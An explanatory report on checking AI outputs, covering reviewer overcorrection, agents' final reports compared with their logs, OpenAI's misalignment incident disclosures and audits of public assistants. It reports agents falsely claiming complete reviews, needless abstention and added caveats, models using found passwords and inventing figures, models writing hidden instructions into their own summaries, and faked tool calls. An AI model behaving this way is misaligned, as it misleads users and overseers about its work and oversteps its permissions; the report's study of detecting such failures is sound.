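Reviewer models criticise good drafts as well as bad ones, so as the writer improves and makes fewer real mistakes, a larger share of the criticisms is wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested an older system, SE-Agent, whose reviewer criticises a whole plan. The reviewer's criticisms were right 99% of the time with the weakest writer, but only 49% of the time with the strongest. Of 95 unneeded corrections to plans written by Claude Opus 4.6, 40 lowered the score. In one kind of failure, the reviewer criticised a flight and the agent rewrote the whole trip, losing meals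 and sights that had been fine.

When a task has no single right answer, a reviewer may make changes just because it can. Stav and colleagues had models play Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to a set of target words. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved, so this isn't a general rule, but when a reviewer rewrites nearly everything, the prompt may be at fault.

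Review can also make useful answers evasive. A reviewer looking for problems can nearly always find a missing caveat, but adding three caveats to a reply about a refund doesn't improve it. Altinisik and colleagues measured one form of this problem, needless abstention, which they define as declining a question that the original model had answered correctly. With Gemma-2-9B, their method did this on 4.8% of questions, compared with 13.4% for an older method that trains a model to decline whatever it previously got wrong. With the small Qwen2.5-3B, abstaining whenever several sampled answers disagreed caused needless abstention on 40.6% of questions. With that check, 1.7% of answers were wrong and just 14.8% were right.

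Finally, review takes time, because the system has to hold the draft until the reviewer finishes. If the draft takes 3.7 seconds, as in NVIDIA's test without streaming, and a critique and a rewrite each take as long, the user waits about 11 seconds. Token savings reported by Zhang and colleagues imply that PIVOT's four stages added roughly 100,000 tokens per solved task on long planning tasks, and two rival methods added about four times as many. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that in small models, accuracy eventually falls as self-correction gets longer. The model would probably take longer to write even a simple checklist than a message as short as the kettle reply.

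## Whether agents' final reports match what they did

When an agent finishes a long task, much of its final response describes what it did, such as which files it read, what it changed and which tests it ran. The user normally has to trust this description, but the system keeps a log of the agent's tool calls and their results. A reviewer can check the description against this log without searching the web. A reviewer that reads only the response can judge whether it is clear and complete, but not whether the agent did the work it describes.

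An overclaim is a final response that reports work which the agent's own record shows it did not do. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially this definition, which doesn't depend on the agent's intent or on whether the delivered work is correct. If the kettle shop's agent reports a refund after the refund software returned an error, that is an overclaim. A wrong arrival time is not an overclaim, because it is a false statement about the world rather than about the agent's work. Like any groundedness check, a comparison with the log passes a false reply if the log is wrong in the same way.

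### One report checked by hand

Suppose the shop's agent ends its turn with this message: "I checked your order and our returns policy, refunded $40 to your card and emailed you a receipt. The money should arrive within five working days. I'm sorry the kettle broke in the post." The log has three entries:

1. Look up order 123. Result: one kettle, $40, delivered six days ago.
2. Refund $40 for order 123 to the original card. Result: accepted.
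3. Email a receipt to the customer. Result: error, address rejected.

The checker lists the claims in the message and looks for the log entry that bears on each.

| Claim | Log entry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent checked the order | 1 | Supported |
| It checked the returns policy | None | Contradicted, if the log is complete |
| It refunded $40 to the card | 2 | Supported |
| It emailed a receipt | 3 | Contradicted |
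| The money should arrive within five working days | None | Unverifiable |
| The kettle broke in the post | None | Unverifiable |

A missing entry counts against a claim only if doing the work would always have left one. If the shop had put its returns policy in the agent's standing instructions, the agent could have consulted it without a tool call, and the verdict on the second claim would change to "unverifiable". A "supported" verdict also depends on the claim's wording. The second entry shows that the refund software accepted the request, which supports "refunded" but wouldn't support "the money is in your account".

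The two unverifiable claims are not overclaims. However, the stated cause of the damage looks like a guess, since the customer said only that the kettle arrived broken. The system can then have the agent rewrite the message to leave out the policy check and say that the email failed.

### Five file reviews

OverclaimBench, which Smyth and colleagues introduced in September 2026, tests whether agents describe their own work truthfully when nobody has obstructed it. An agent has to review a large set of files, write a one-page brief and explain how it scoped the review. The five tasks are auditing the security of a billing service (100 files), reviewing a cloud infrastructure (100), deciding whether a payments service is ready for release (221), vetting mathematical proofs (240), and planning a software team's next stretch of work from its backlog (519). Each of the eight commercial models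 can take in all of a task's files at once, so those models could have read everything.

The commercial models ran in their makers' own coding tools, and four open models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool. The twelve models completed 1,140 runs in total, 20 per model on each task, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code.

Software then worked out from the log which files the agent had opened. A file counted as opened if the model had received at least one line unique to it, whether through a direct read, a search or a helper agent. Seeing the file's name in a directory listing did not count. A judge model then compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of unopened files, and decided whether the agent had disclosed that it left files unopened, failed to mention it or claimed a full review.

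In 774 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unopened. Its report misled the user in 622 of these (80.4%), explicitly claiming a full review in 409 and failing to mention the gap in the other 213. At most 366 reports could have truthfully claimed a full review, so more than half of such claims in these tests were false.

Some of the false claims were extreme. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported reading all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the 221 files in the release check and told the user that it had read every one, "not a sample". It missed a defect in one of the 46 files it never opened.

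Omissions are harder to spot. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had read nothing from 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show the model what is in it. Another Opus 5 run reported its coverage honestly. It gave the number of proofs it had read from each group and described the largest unread group as "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

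The share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report ranged from 59.0% for Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Counting only explicit false claims would give a very different ranking. Grok-4.6 made such claims in 9.8% of its incomplete reviews, but it did not mention the gap in another 65.9%.

### Missed defects

Before the tests, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four serious defects, such as a service that stored full payment-card numbers, in each set of files. In a second judgement, the same judge model recorded which defects each report identified.

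| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had received all the lines needed to identify them, and almost none otherwise, so the false claim itself probably had little to do with the misses. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, partly because many of them were reviewing proofs, where the defects were harder to find. But their users knew the review was partial and could ask for the rest.

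Even if an agent reads a file, it may not check it. Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off on a single faulty proof. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, approved the proof and reported that it had checked the argument line by line. A reviewer can confirm from the log that the model received those lines, but not that it checked them.

### The lenient rule and the judge

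Seeing one line of a file is very little evidence that an agent reviewed it. GPT-5.6-sol opened all 240 proofs but saw only 57% of their lines, yet its statement that it had read all 240 counted as accurate. Among runs that opened every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines. Under a stricter rule, more reviews would have counted as incomplete and more statements as overclaims.

The rule is strict in one respect, because it counts a review as incomplete if the agent left even one of 519 files unopened. Few users would mind an overclaim from an agent that had missed one or two trivial files, but agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

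The choice of tasks matters more for how far the 67.9% applies elsewhere. Smyth and colleagues spread the evidence across many files, partly because simpler sets didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so an agent that has to read only five files will probably do much better. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Claude models.

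The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, only had to interpret the wording of each report, because software had already established which files were unopened. Smyth and colleagues had it judge all 774 incomplete runs eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report had claimed a full review or merely failed to mention the gap, and both count as misleading. Repeated judging can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time, so human labels for a sample of the reports would be a better test of its accuracy.

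### Delegation to helper agents

An agent can hand part of a task to subagents, separate agents that do some of the reading and report back. Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models another 1,200 times, requiring delegation in half the runs and forbidding it in the rest.

| | Delegation forbidden | Delegation required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
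| Incomplete reviews, of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Share of incomplete reviews that misled the user | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation reduced the number of misleading reports from 276 to 183, because far fewer reviews were incomplete. For a user who sees only the final report, the risk of being misled on these tasks fell from 46% to about 31%. The last row may seem to show that delegation made the agents less honest, but its percentages are hard to compare because the reviews that remained incomplete are a different group from those in the first column.

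Delegating work to helpers also makes the checking harder. The main agent may know only what its helpers told it, and Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on their claims without verifying them. A release check that reads only the main agent's log could wrongly flag a file as unread when a helper had read it, or accept a helper's claim as evidence. Smyth and colleagues avoided both problems by collecting the helpers' logs as well.

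### Reports from ordinary development work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied less contrived tasks. They examined 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions in SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between software developers and coding agents. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those reports contained two or more.

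"Unfaithful" is a broader term than "overclaim". It covers any claim about the work that the records contradict or that goes further than they justify, including a wrong explanation of why a program failed. The share of reports with an overclaim is presumably lower. But Yang and colleagues didn't count claims they couldn't settle, so they may have missed some unfaithful ones. The developers had all agreed to log their sessions and worked on public projects, so the figure may not apply to company software.

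To see what goes wrong, Yang and colleagues analysed a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported.

| Kind of problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", when the work had gone to the wrong place |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | A list of pending tasks grew to 14, when it had ten |
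| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | One component caused the silence in an audio program, though no test had isolated it |
| Evidence from the wrong source, object or version | 8.3% | A new version was "deployed and healthy", when the health result was for the old one |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims had more than one problem. The shares describe the errors that users notice, which may differ from the ones users miss. For example, a developer will soon find out that a feature doesn't work, but may never count the pending tasks.

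The "Done" example shows why success in earlier steps is weak evidence that the final report is accurate. The user had asked the agent to update a pull request, which is a proposal to add changes to a project, in this case from the contributor's own copy of the code. The agent merged some changes and passed 225 tests, but it uploaded the result to the main copy instead of the contributor's. The test results were real, so a checker would have accepted the report unless it also looked at the pull request.

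Sorting out such a claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. A few long cases raised these averages, and the medians were three turns and 5.6 minutes. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 17.9% in other sessions. Some of that was surely annoyance that the software still didn't work, and an accurate report would have reduced that annoyance only a little.

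### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which automates comparing a report with the log. It uses GPT-6 Astra and receives the full report and the relevant record of the work before it, but none of the user's later complaints. It picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the record, and labels it faithful or unfaithful, giving the evidence and a reason. Its instructions draw on the problems found in the disputed claims, so it looks for things like a test that covered less than reported.

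In the baseline, the same model received the same material and was asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The comparison covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims missed | 13.0% | 40.3% |
| Faithful claims flagged | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| Flags that were right | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 averages two F1 scores, one for finding unfaithful claims and one for recognising faithful ones. FaithDetector scored 88.9% on unfaithful claims and 97.2% on faithful ones. Finding unfaithful claims matters more for a release check, and FaithDetector beat the baseline by 21 points on that score, compared with 13 points on macro-F1.

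Reports in this test averaged about six claims. If false alarms are independent, a report with six faithful claims has about a 13% chance of being flagged at least once. That rate would be tolerable if a flag only sent the report back to the agent with the relevant log entry, but it is too high for blocking reports outright. Yang and colleagues likewise recommend that such checks support human review rather than replace it.

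The reliability of these figures depends on the human labels. One author labelled the reports and another verified the labels, which catches fewer errors than two people labelling independently. They couldn't restore the original computers and rerun the work. The evaluation also leaves out claims they couldn't settle, which are likely to be the hardest. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may share errors with the detector.

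FaithDetector and the human labellers sometimes disagreed about how much proof a claim needs. In one report, an agent said an installation command had created a file. The file hadn't existed before, the command had succeeded, and it normally creates that file, so the labellers accepted the claim. FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had checked for the file afterwards. FaithDetector was more useful on another report, where it caught a false claim that a page had "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down. The code had a "Load more" button instead, and the baseline had found no clear problem.

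### Reports that admit partial work

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents, then compared 61 of their final reports with the records. It counted a report as unsupported only if the records contradicted it, a narrower test than the one for SWE-chat. Nine reports (15%) were unsupported, all of them among the 40 that claimed the work was complete. The other 21 admitted partial completion or failure.

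If the nine had been spread at random among the 61 reports, there would have been only about a 1.6% chance that the agent claimed to have finished in all of them. The pattern is therefore probably real, but with only 21 reports in which the agent admitted not finishing, the true rate among such reports could be as high as 13%. Part of the pattern also arises because an agent that writes "I couldn't finish this" makes fewer claims that the records could contradict. A company that can't check every report could reasonably start with those in which the agent claims success.

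Several of the nine described work that the agent had done, but on a different version from the one it delivered. In one case, GPT-5.5 listed improvements from a later round of development, but the system had kept an earlier version without them. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a final file that differed from every version it had run. A check therefore has to confirm both that each claimed action happened and that it applied to the delivered version, because the tests in a log may have been run on a version that was later discarded.

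The agents these coding agents built had the same problem. In 13 of 33 runs where a coding agent added features to an existing agent, the resulting agent reported at least one outcome that its own logs or stored data contradicted.

### What users notice

Users complain about false reports from agents, but their complaints can't show how common these reports are. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) uses 163,487 Reddit posts to sort what goes wrong when people delegate work to agents into 23 categories. The category closest to overclaiming, "execution misrepresentation", covers agents that misstate the actions they took. It made up 10.3% of the 6,623 failures that a classifier found in the posts. The three more common categories were running without making progress, ignoring an instruction and departing from the agreed plan.

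That 10.3% is a share of complaints, and people are more likely to post about failures they notice and find annoying. Mittal and colleagues therefore showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users. How often these users had experienced each failure barely correlated with how often it appeared on Reddit.

The users tended to rate the failures they considered most serious as the hardest to notice. They rated execution misrepresentation as both serious and hard to notice, though only 14 to 17 people rated each category. If they are right, complaints will understate how often it happens, so a company can't rely on its customers to find false reports and has to compare a sample of reports with the logs.

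### OpenAI's disclosures

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of what the framework calls "unexpected or concerning model behavior". According to *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026), all six cases involved unreleased research models or training runs. The reports describe individual cases, so they show that a model can behave this way but not how often it does.

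In one case, a model answering questions about earnings figures searched public code for passwords to data services and used one that it found. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made them up. In another case, models uploaded data to temporary file-hosting sites so that they could cite it. A citation check that only opened the link would have found the data, but a reviewer could see from the log that the models had uploaded it themselves.

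In two other cases, models wrote instructions during training. Constantin reports that GPT-5.6 Sol added instructions to hide mistakes and to invent missing data without saying so. An unreleased model in the Astra family added unauthorised instructions to its own compaction summaries, the condensed notes a model continues from when its earlier work no longer fits in its memory. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Instructions in these notes can affect every later step, including the final report.

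A log-based check therefore shouldn't treat the model's own notes as a record of what it did. Tool calls in a transcript can also be faked. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, into an incident in which agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The investigation found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The safest log is one that the surrounding software writes and the agent can't change.

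### Why agents overclaim

One proposed cause is that training rewards reports of success. Companies often train an agent by having a grader score its attempts and reinforcing those that score well. If the grader reads the final report but can't tell whether the agent did the work, a false claim to have reviewed everything can score as well as a true one, and admitting that some work wasn't done may score worse.

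There is some direct evidence that models can learn to make false claims of success when training rewards the appearance of it. OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that only looked successful. Yang and colleagues describe a model trained to predict how a computer would respond to an agent's actions. It learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge model without making the predictions more accurate. But neither example shows that the same thing caused the overclaims in OverclaimBench, and Smyth and colleagues say their tests can't determine whether it did.

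They also suggest a different explanation, in which the grader made no mistakes. If the training tasks were short, the agent may always have done the work before reporting it. Training would then never have distinguished completing a task from claiming to have completed it, and the agent would claim work it hadn't done only when the work became tedious. Both explanations predict more overclaiming on long tasks, so METR's finding that models cheat most on its hardest tasks fits either. Telling them apart would take a training experiment, such as one that kept the tasks the same but varied whether the grader had access to the log.

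Attempts to fix the problem give only limited evidence about its cause. To reduce o3's false claims, OpenAI trained it on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. In OverclaimBench, the later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports on 93.6% of the reviews they left incomplete. This suggests that honesty about impossible tasks doesn't automatically carry over to tasks that are possible but long, though nobody tested the same models without such training.

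GPT-6 Astra is newer than any OpenAI model in OverclaimBench. OpenAI reports that it changed several parts of Astra's training, including how it grades attempts. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, but the flags cover many kinds of misbehaviour besides false reports, and it is unclear which training change helped because OpenAI made several at once.

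If a grader punished every false claim, an agent could avoid punishment by reporting almost nothing. Yang and colleagues propose testing for this by having the evaluator write three reports on the same finished work: one overstated, one accurate and one so cautious that it leaves out real progress. All three should get the same score for the work, but only the accurate one should get full marks for reporting. A grader that scores the cautious report highest would teach the kettle shop's agent to write "I looked into your order" after it had already refunded the $40.

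## Audits and incidents from assistants in public use

A company can compare an agent's report with its log, but outside testers of a public assistant see only the final response. They usually don't know what the first draft looked like or which release checks the response passed. They can still measure how often faulty answers reach people despite the company's precautions. Auditors do this by putting the same questions to several assistants and grading the answers. News reports and court records document individual failures, some in enough detail to work out what information a check would have needed to catch them.

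### 2,709 answers about the news

One of the largest audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity with 30 questions that audiences had asked, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Each time, they asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. ChatGPT ran GPT-4o and Gemini ran 2.5 Flash. The other two products didn't let users choose a model.

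The broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025. According to Search Engine Journal, many of the broadcasters normally block AI assistants from their sites but lifted the blocks for the test, so the assistants had better access to news than usual.

Journalists from the broadcasters then graded 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising, which means adding a slant that the source doesn't have. They rated each answer on each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues.

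| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | With a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini's sourcing issues raised the headline figure of 45% considerably. A sourcing issue could be a missing source, a source that didn't support the claim, or a claim about sources that nobody could verify. Significant accuracy issues, including inaccurate quotations, appeared in 20% of answers, and the rate for each of the four assistants was between 18% and 22%.

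The graders were well placed to notice when an assistant misquoted their own articles. They also had a stake in the result, since the EBU and BBC use it to argue for more control over how AI companies use their content. That stake matters more in judging whether an answer gave enough context than in identifying a wrong date.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's sample with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, and the share with a significant accuracy issue fell from 31% to 25%. The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity and the second used free ones, so the underlying models may have improved more than these figures suggest. No repeat on the same scale seems to have appeared in 2026, and the models tested in 2025 are now old, so the 2025 audit is a better guide to which kinds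 of error get through than to how often they do now.

### What would have caught them

Some of the errors needed very little to catch.

| Answer | Fault | What a check would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot: the current pope is Francis, who died on 21 April 2025 | It contradicts itself | The answer alone |
| Perplexity: a union leader's words on pay cuts | The wording differs from the article cited | The cited article |
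| Gemini: US tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items" | The tariffs were a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking | The cited White House page |
| Copilot: a bird flu vaccine trial is under way in Oxford | The source was a BBC article from 2006 | The article and its date |
| Gemini: NASA astronauts have not been stuck in space | Two had spent nine months there after a malfunction | Outside news reports |

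The misquotations are the most surprising errors, because quotations are easy to check. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had a significant problem with them. In the answer about pay cuts, Perplexity also gave two quotations that the BBC couldn't find. Either these products didn't check quotations in mid-2025, or the check didn't stop the answers from being shown.

A simple groundedness check would have passed the claim about the vaccine trial, since the article presumably reported one. Outdated information was among the most common problems the broadcasters found. For example, several assistants still named Francis as pope weeks after his successor's election.

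The assistants refused to answer only 17 of the full set of 3,113 questions, which included local ones. The EBU and BBC cite a similar trend from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. In its tests, chatbots left 31% of questions unanswered in August 2024 and none a year later, while the rate of false information nearly doubled.

### Differences from the laboratory

Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8% of the FACTS search questions correctly in December 2025, but only 55% of the answers in the news audit had no significant issue. Most of that gap arises because an audited answer had to satisfy all five criteria, so a correct answer with a bad link could fail. On accuracy alone, 80% of the audited answers had no significant issue, which is fairly close to the FACTS score even though the audit tested older models.

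The questions also differ, since FACTS mostly avoids facts that change. When the broadcasters asked about the Myanmar earthquake, where the death toll kept changing, 47% of answers had significant issues other than sourcing, compared with 9% when they asked how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup. An audit with more questions like the World Cup one would have produced a much lower overall rate, so the 45% doesn't measure how often an assistant fails on other requests, such as for a recipe.

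An audit can't measure the miss rate of a release check either. Suppose 20% of the answers that users receive are faulty. The assistant might have no check and write faulty drafts 20% of the time. Or half its drafts might be faulty, and a check with no false alarms might catch 75% of them and have the model try again until a draft passes. The share of released answers that are faulty would then be 0.125/0.625, or 20%. An outsider couldn't tell these cases apart, though in the second the check reduces the faulty share from 50% to 20%. The low refusal rate in the news audit shows only that few drafts ended in a visible block.

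### AI search, health and law

Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025), in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, tested whether AI search tools could identify the source of a passage. They took excerpts from 200 news articles and asked eight tools for the headline, publisher, date and link. More than 60% of the 1,600 answers were wrong, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 answers.

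The two researchers had picked excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results. A check could have run that search, but the search would not have helped with the opinions and disputed events in the broadcasters' questions, so the two audits measure rather different abilities.

Health answers can be harder to check, because the right answer often depends on the person. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for age, sex or ethnicity. A reader with liver disease could have concluded that their result was fine. A fact-check might well have confirmed each number and still missed the problem, because the search query didn't include the reader's age. Google removed the summaries for those searches.

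Bean and colleagues (2025) show in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* that people using a model can do much worse than the model does alone. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would. Given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group.

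Part of the loss came from users who left out symptoms, and part from users who didn't take up a correct suggestion. A release check might notice that symptoms are missing and have the assistant ask about them, but it can't see whether the user takes up a suggestion, because that happens after the response is sent. The models are from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking questions, but the experiment is a good reason not to treat a score on medical questions as a measure of safety in public use.

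The main figures for legal assistants come from a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites it for hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. The researchers asked just over 200 questions of commercial research tools that search a legal database before answering. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. Many of the questions were deliberately difficult, and some contained false premises, so the tools should do better on a lawyer's ordinary queries. The tests date from 2024, and the products have since changed.

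### Three customer-service bots

Companies rarely publish their chatbots' mistakes, so the known cases are the ones that customers took to a reporter, a tribunal or a web forum, and the amusing ones spread most widely. *3 Times Customer Chatbots Went Rogue* (Mitchell, 2025) mentions a delivery company's bot that called its owner the worst delivery company in the world, and a Virgin Money bot that objected to the word "virgin". The Virgin Money case looks like a false alarm, which is unusual among reported cases because a customer who gets a needless refusal normally tries again or phones.

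Ball (2026), in *This Week in AI Docs*, summarises a September 2026 report by the television station NBC 5 Chicago about a United Airlines customer who asked a chatbot how long her $200 travel credit would last. The chatbot answered that it would stay active for five years, and she kept a screenshot. A few weeks later, United emailed her that the credit would expire on 27 September, and she says staff told her the limit was one year. United said the bot had given her "the wrong information for her situation", because the expiry depends on how a customer received the funds. The airline also pointed to a disclaimer that the bot's information may not always be complete. After the station got involved, United sent her a $200 travel certificate.

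Comparing the answer with United's general rules might not have caught this, because five years may be right for some credits, as Ball points out. The check would have had to look up in her account how she got the $200, or at least detect that the answer left out the rule's conditions. If the bot had no access to her account, it could have listed the conditions and told her where to find the date.

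Air Canada's chatbot contradicted a page on the company's own website. Now I Know's *The Problem with Customer Support Chatbots* reports that Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022 and that Air Canada offers reduced fares to bereaved travellers. The chatbot told Moffatt he could buy a ticket immediately and claim the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page with the actual policy, which ruled out claims after the trip. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

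In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had written. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot is part of Air Canada's website, and that the company is responsible for all the information on the site, whether on a fixed page or in a conversation. Air Canada owed its customers reasonable care to make sure that information was accurate, and it hadn't shown that it took any. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have followed the link in the chatbot's reply, but the tribunal found that customers have no reason to expect one part of a website to be less reliable than another. It awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

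A small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts, but companies can hardly count on those courts to decide differently. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers as making businesses pay for policies their chatbots invent.

A groundedness check could have caught the error just by comparing the chatbot's answer with the page it had linked to. The conversation took place the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the bot was probably an older and simpler kind of program, but the same check would have worked on its output.

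In April 2025, users of Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, found that it logged them out when they switched computers. When one of them wrote to customer support, a reply signed "Sam" said that a subscription covered only one device as a security measure. Cursor had no such rule, and "Sam" was an AI model. The reply spread on Reddit and Hacker News, where users said they were cancelling their subscriptions. One of the company's founders apologised and attributed the logouts to a recent change in how the program handled logins. Cursor also began to label its AI support emails.

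In the "Sam" case, no document contained the right answer. A check that looked only for contradictions would have found none, because no page stated that people could use two devices. A check that required support for every claim would have flagged the rule if it had access to all the company's policies. But a new draft couldn't have given the real cause if nobody had documented it yet. The system needed to withhold its answer and pass the question to a person, who could have discovered that something was broken.

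### Invented citations in court

In 2023 a judge in New York penalised two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has since collected similar incidents from around the world. His database listed 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

The entries are court decisions. According to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, a decision qualifies if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, though some unconfirmed cases are included as exceptions. Many entries record only a warning. On 12 October, 1,492 of the 2,184 entries were from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of these and lawyers for 587. The smaller *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) also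 mixes suspected and confirmed cases.

The count grew very fast until this year. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 at the end of December 2025, with about 90% from that year. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a US federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". But Robert reports quarterly figures for 2026 that fall from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

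The fall may be partly due to decisions that have not been found yet. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 cases for earlier years. The database had only 712 of those at the end of 2025, so it seems to have gained more than 200 older decisions since, an increase of about a third. If the count for the third quarter of 2026 also grows by a third, it will reach about 500. The earlier quarters may grow too, though probably by less, since Charlotin has had longer to find their decisions. It will take some months to know whether the decline is real.

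Neither the total nor the trend is an error rate. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) counts about 955 documented cases among roughly 40 million filed in US courts since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. This is far below the 17% to 33% that Magesh and colleagues measured, but the figures are compatible because most court cases involve no AI research, the researchers chose difficult questions, careful lawyers remove errors before filing, and some of the remaining errors go unnoticed. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered".

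The database has little information on which assistants or checks failed. Vaquill AI found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 US entries that involve lawyers. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention products made for lawyers. In one recent British case, a senior prosecutor cited a nonexistent case that apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the Guardian's report. A check designed for law firms' chatbots would not have run on that AI answer.

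Different errors need different checks. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) comes from Free Law Project, a non-profit with a free service that matches citations against more than 18 million in its records. The service catches invented cases. It doesn't show whether a real case supports the argument, which takes a careful reading, or whether a later court has overturned it, which takes a separate service that tracks the history of decisions. An AI-written brief can also concede a point that the client didn't need to give up, and only somebody who knows the client's case is likely to notice.

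Better tools may therefore change the kind of error more than they reduce the number of errors. A model that looks up every citation will stop inventing cases, but it can still describe a real one wrongly. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports a Delaware dispute in which opponents complained that a brief contained invented quotations. The lawyer filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the same wrong descriptions of the cases. A system that regenerates a response after a failed quotation check could do the same, and the new draft would pass because it would contain no quotations to check.

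### Whether readers check

Lawyers have a professional duty to verify citations, and hundreds have failed to do so. Ordinary users have less time and no such duty. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link in Google's AI summary on about 1% of the visits where a summary appeared. A low rate is expected because most searches don't matter enough to verify, but it means a company can't rely on its users to find a bad source.

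Citations may even make users think they need to check less. Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers more with citations, even when the researchers had attached them at random. Those who opened the citations trusted the answers less, but this doesn't prove that looking caused the distrust, because people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to look.

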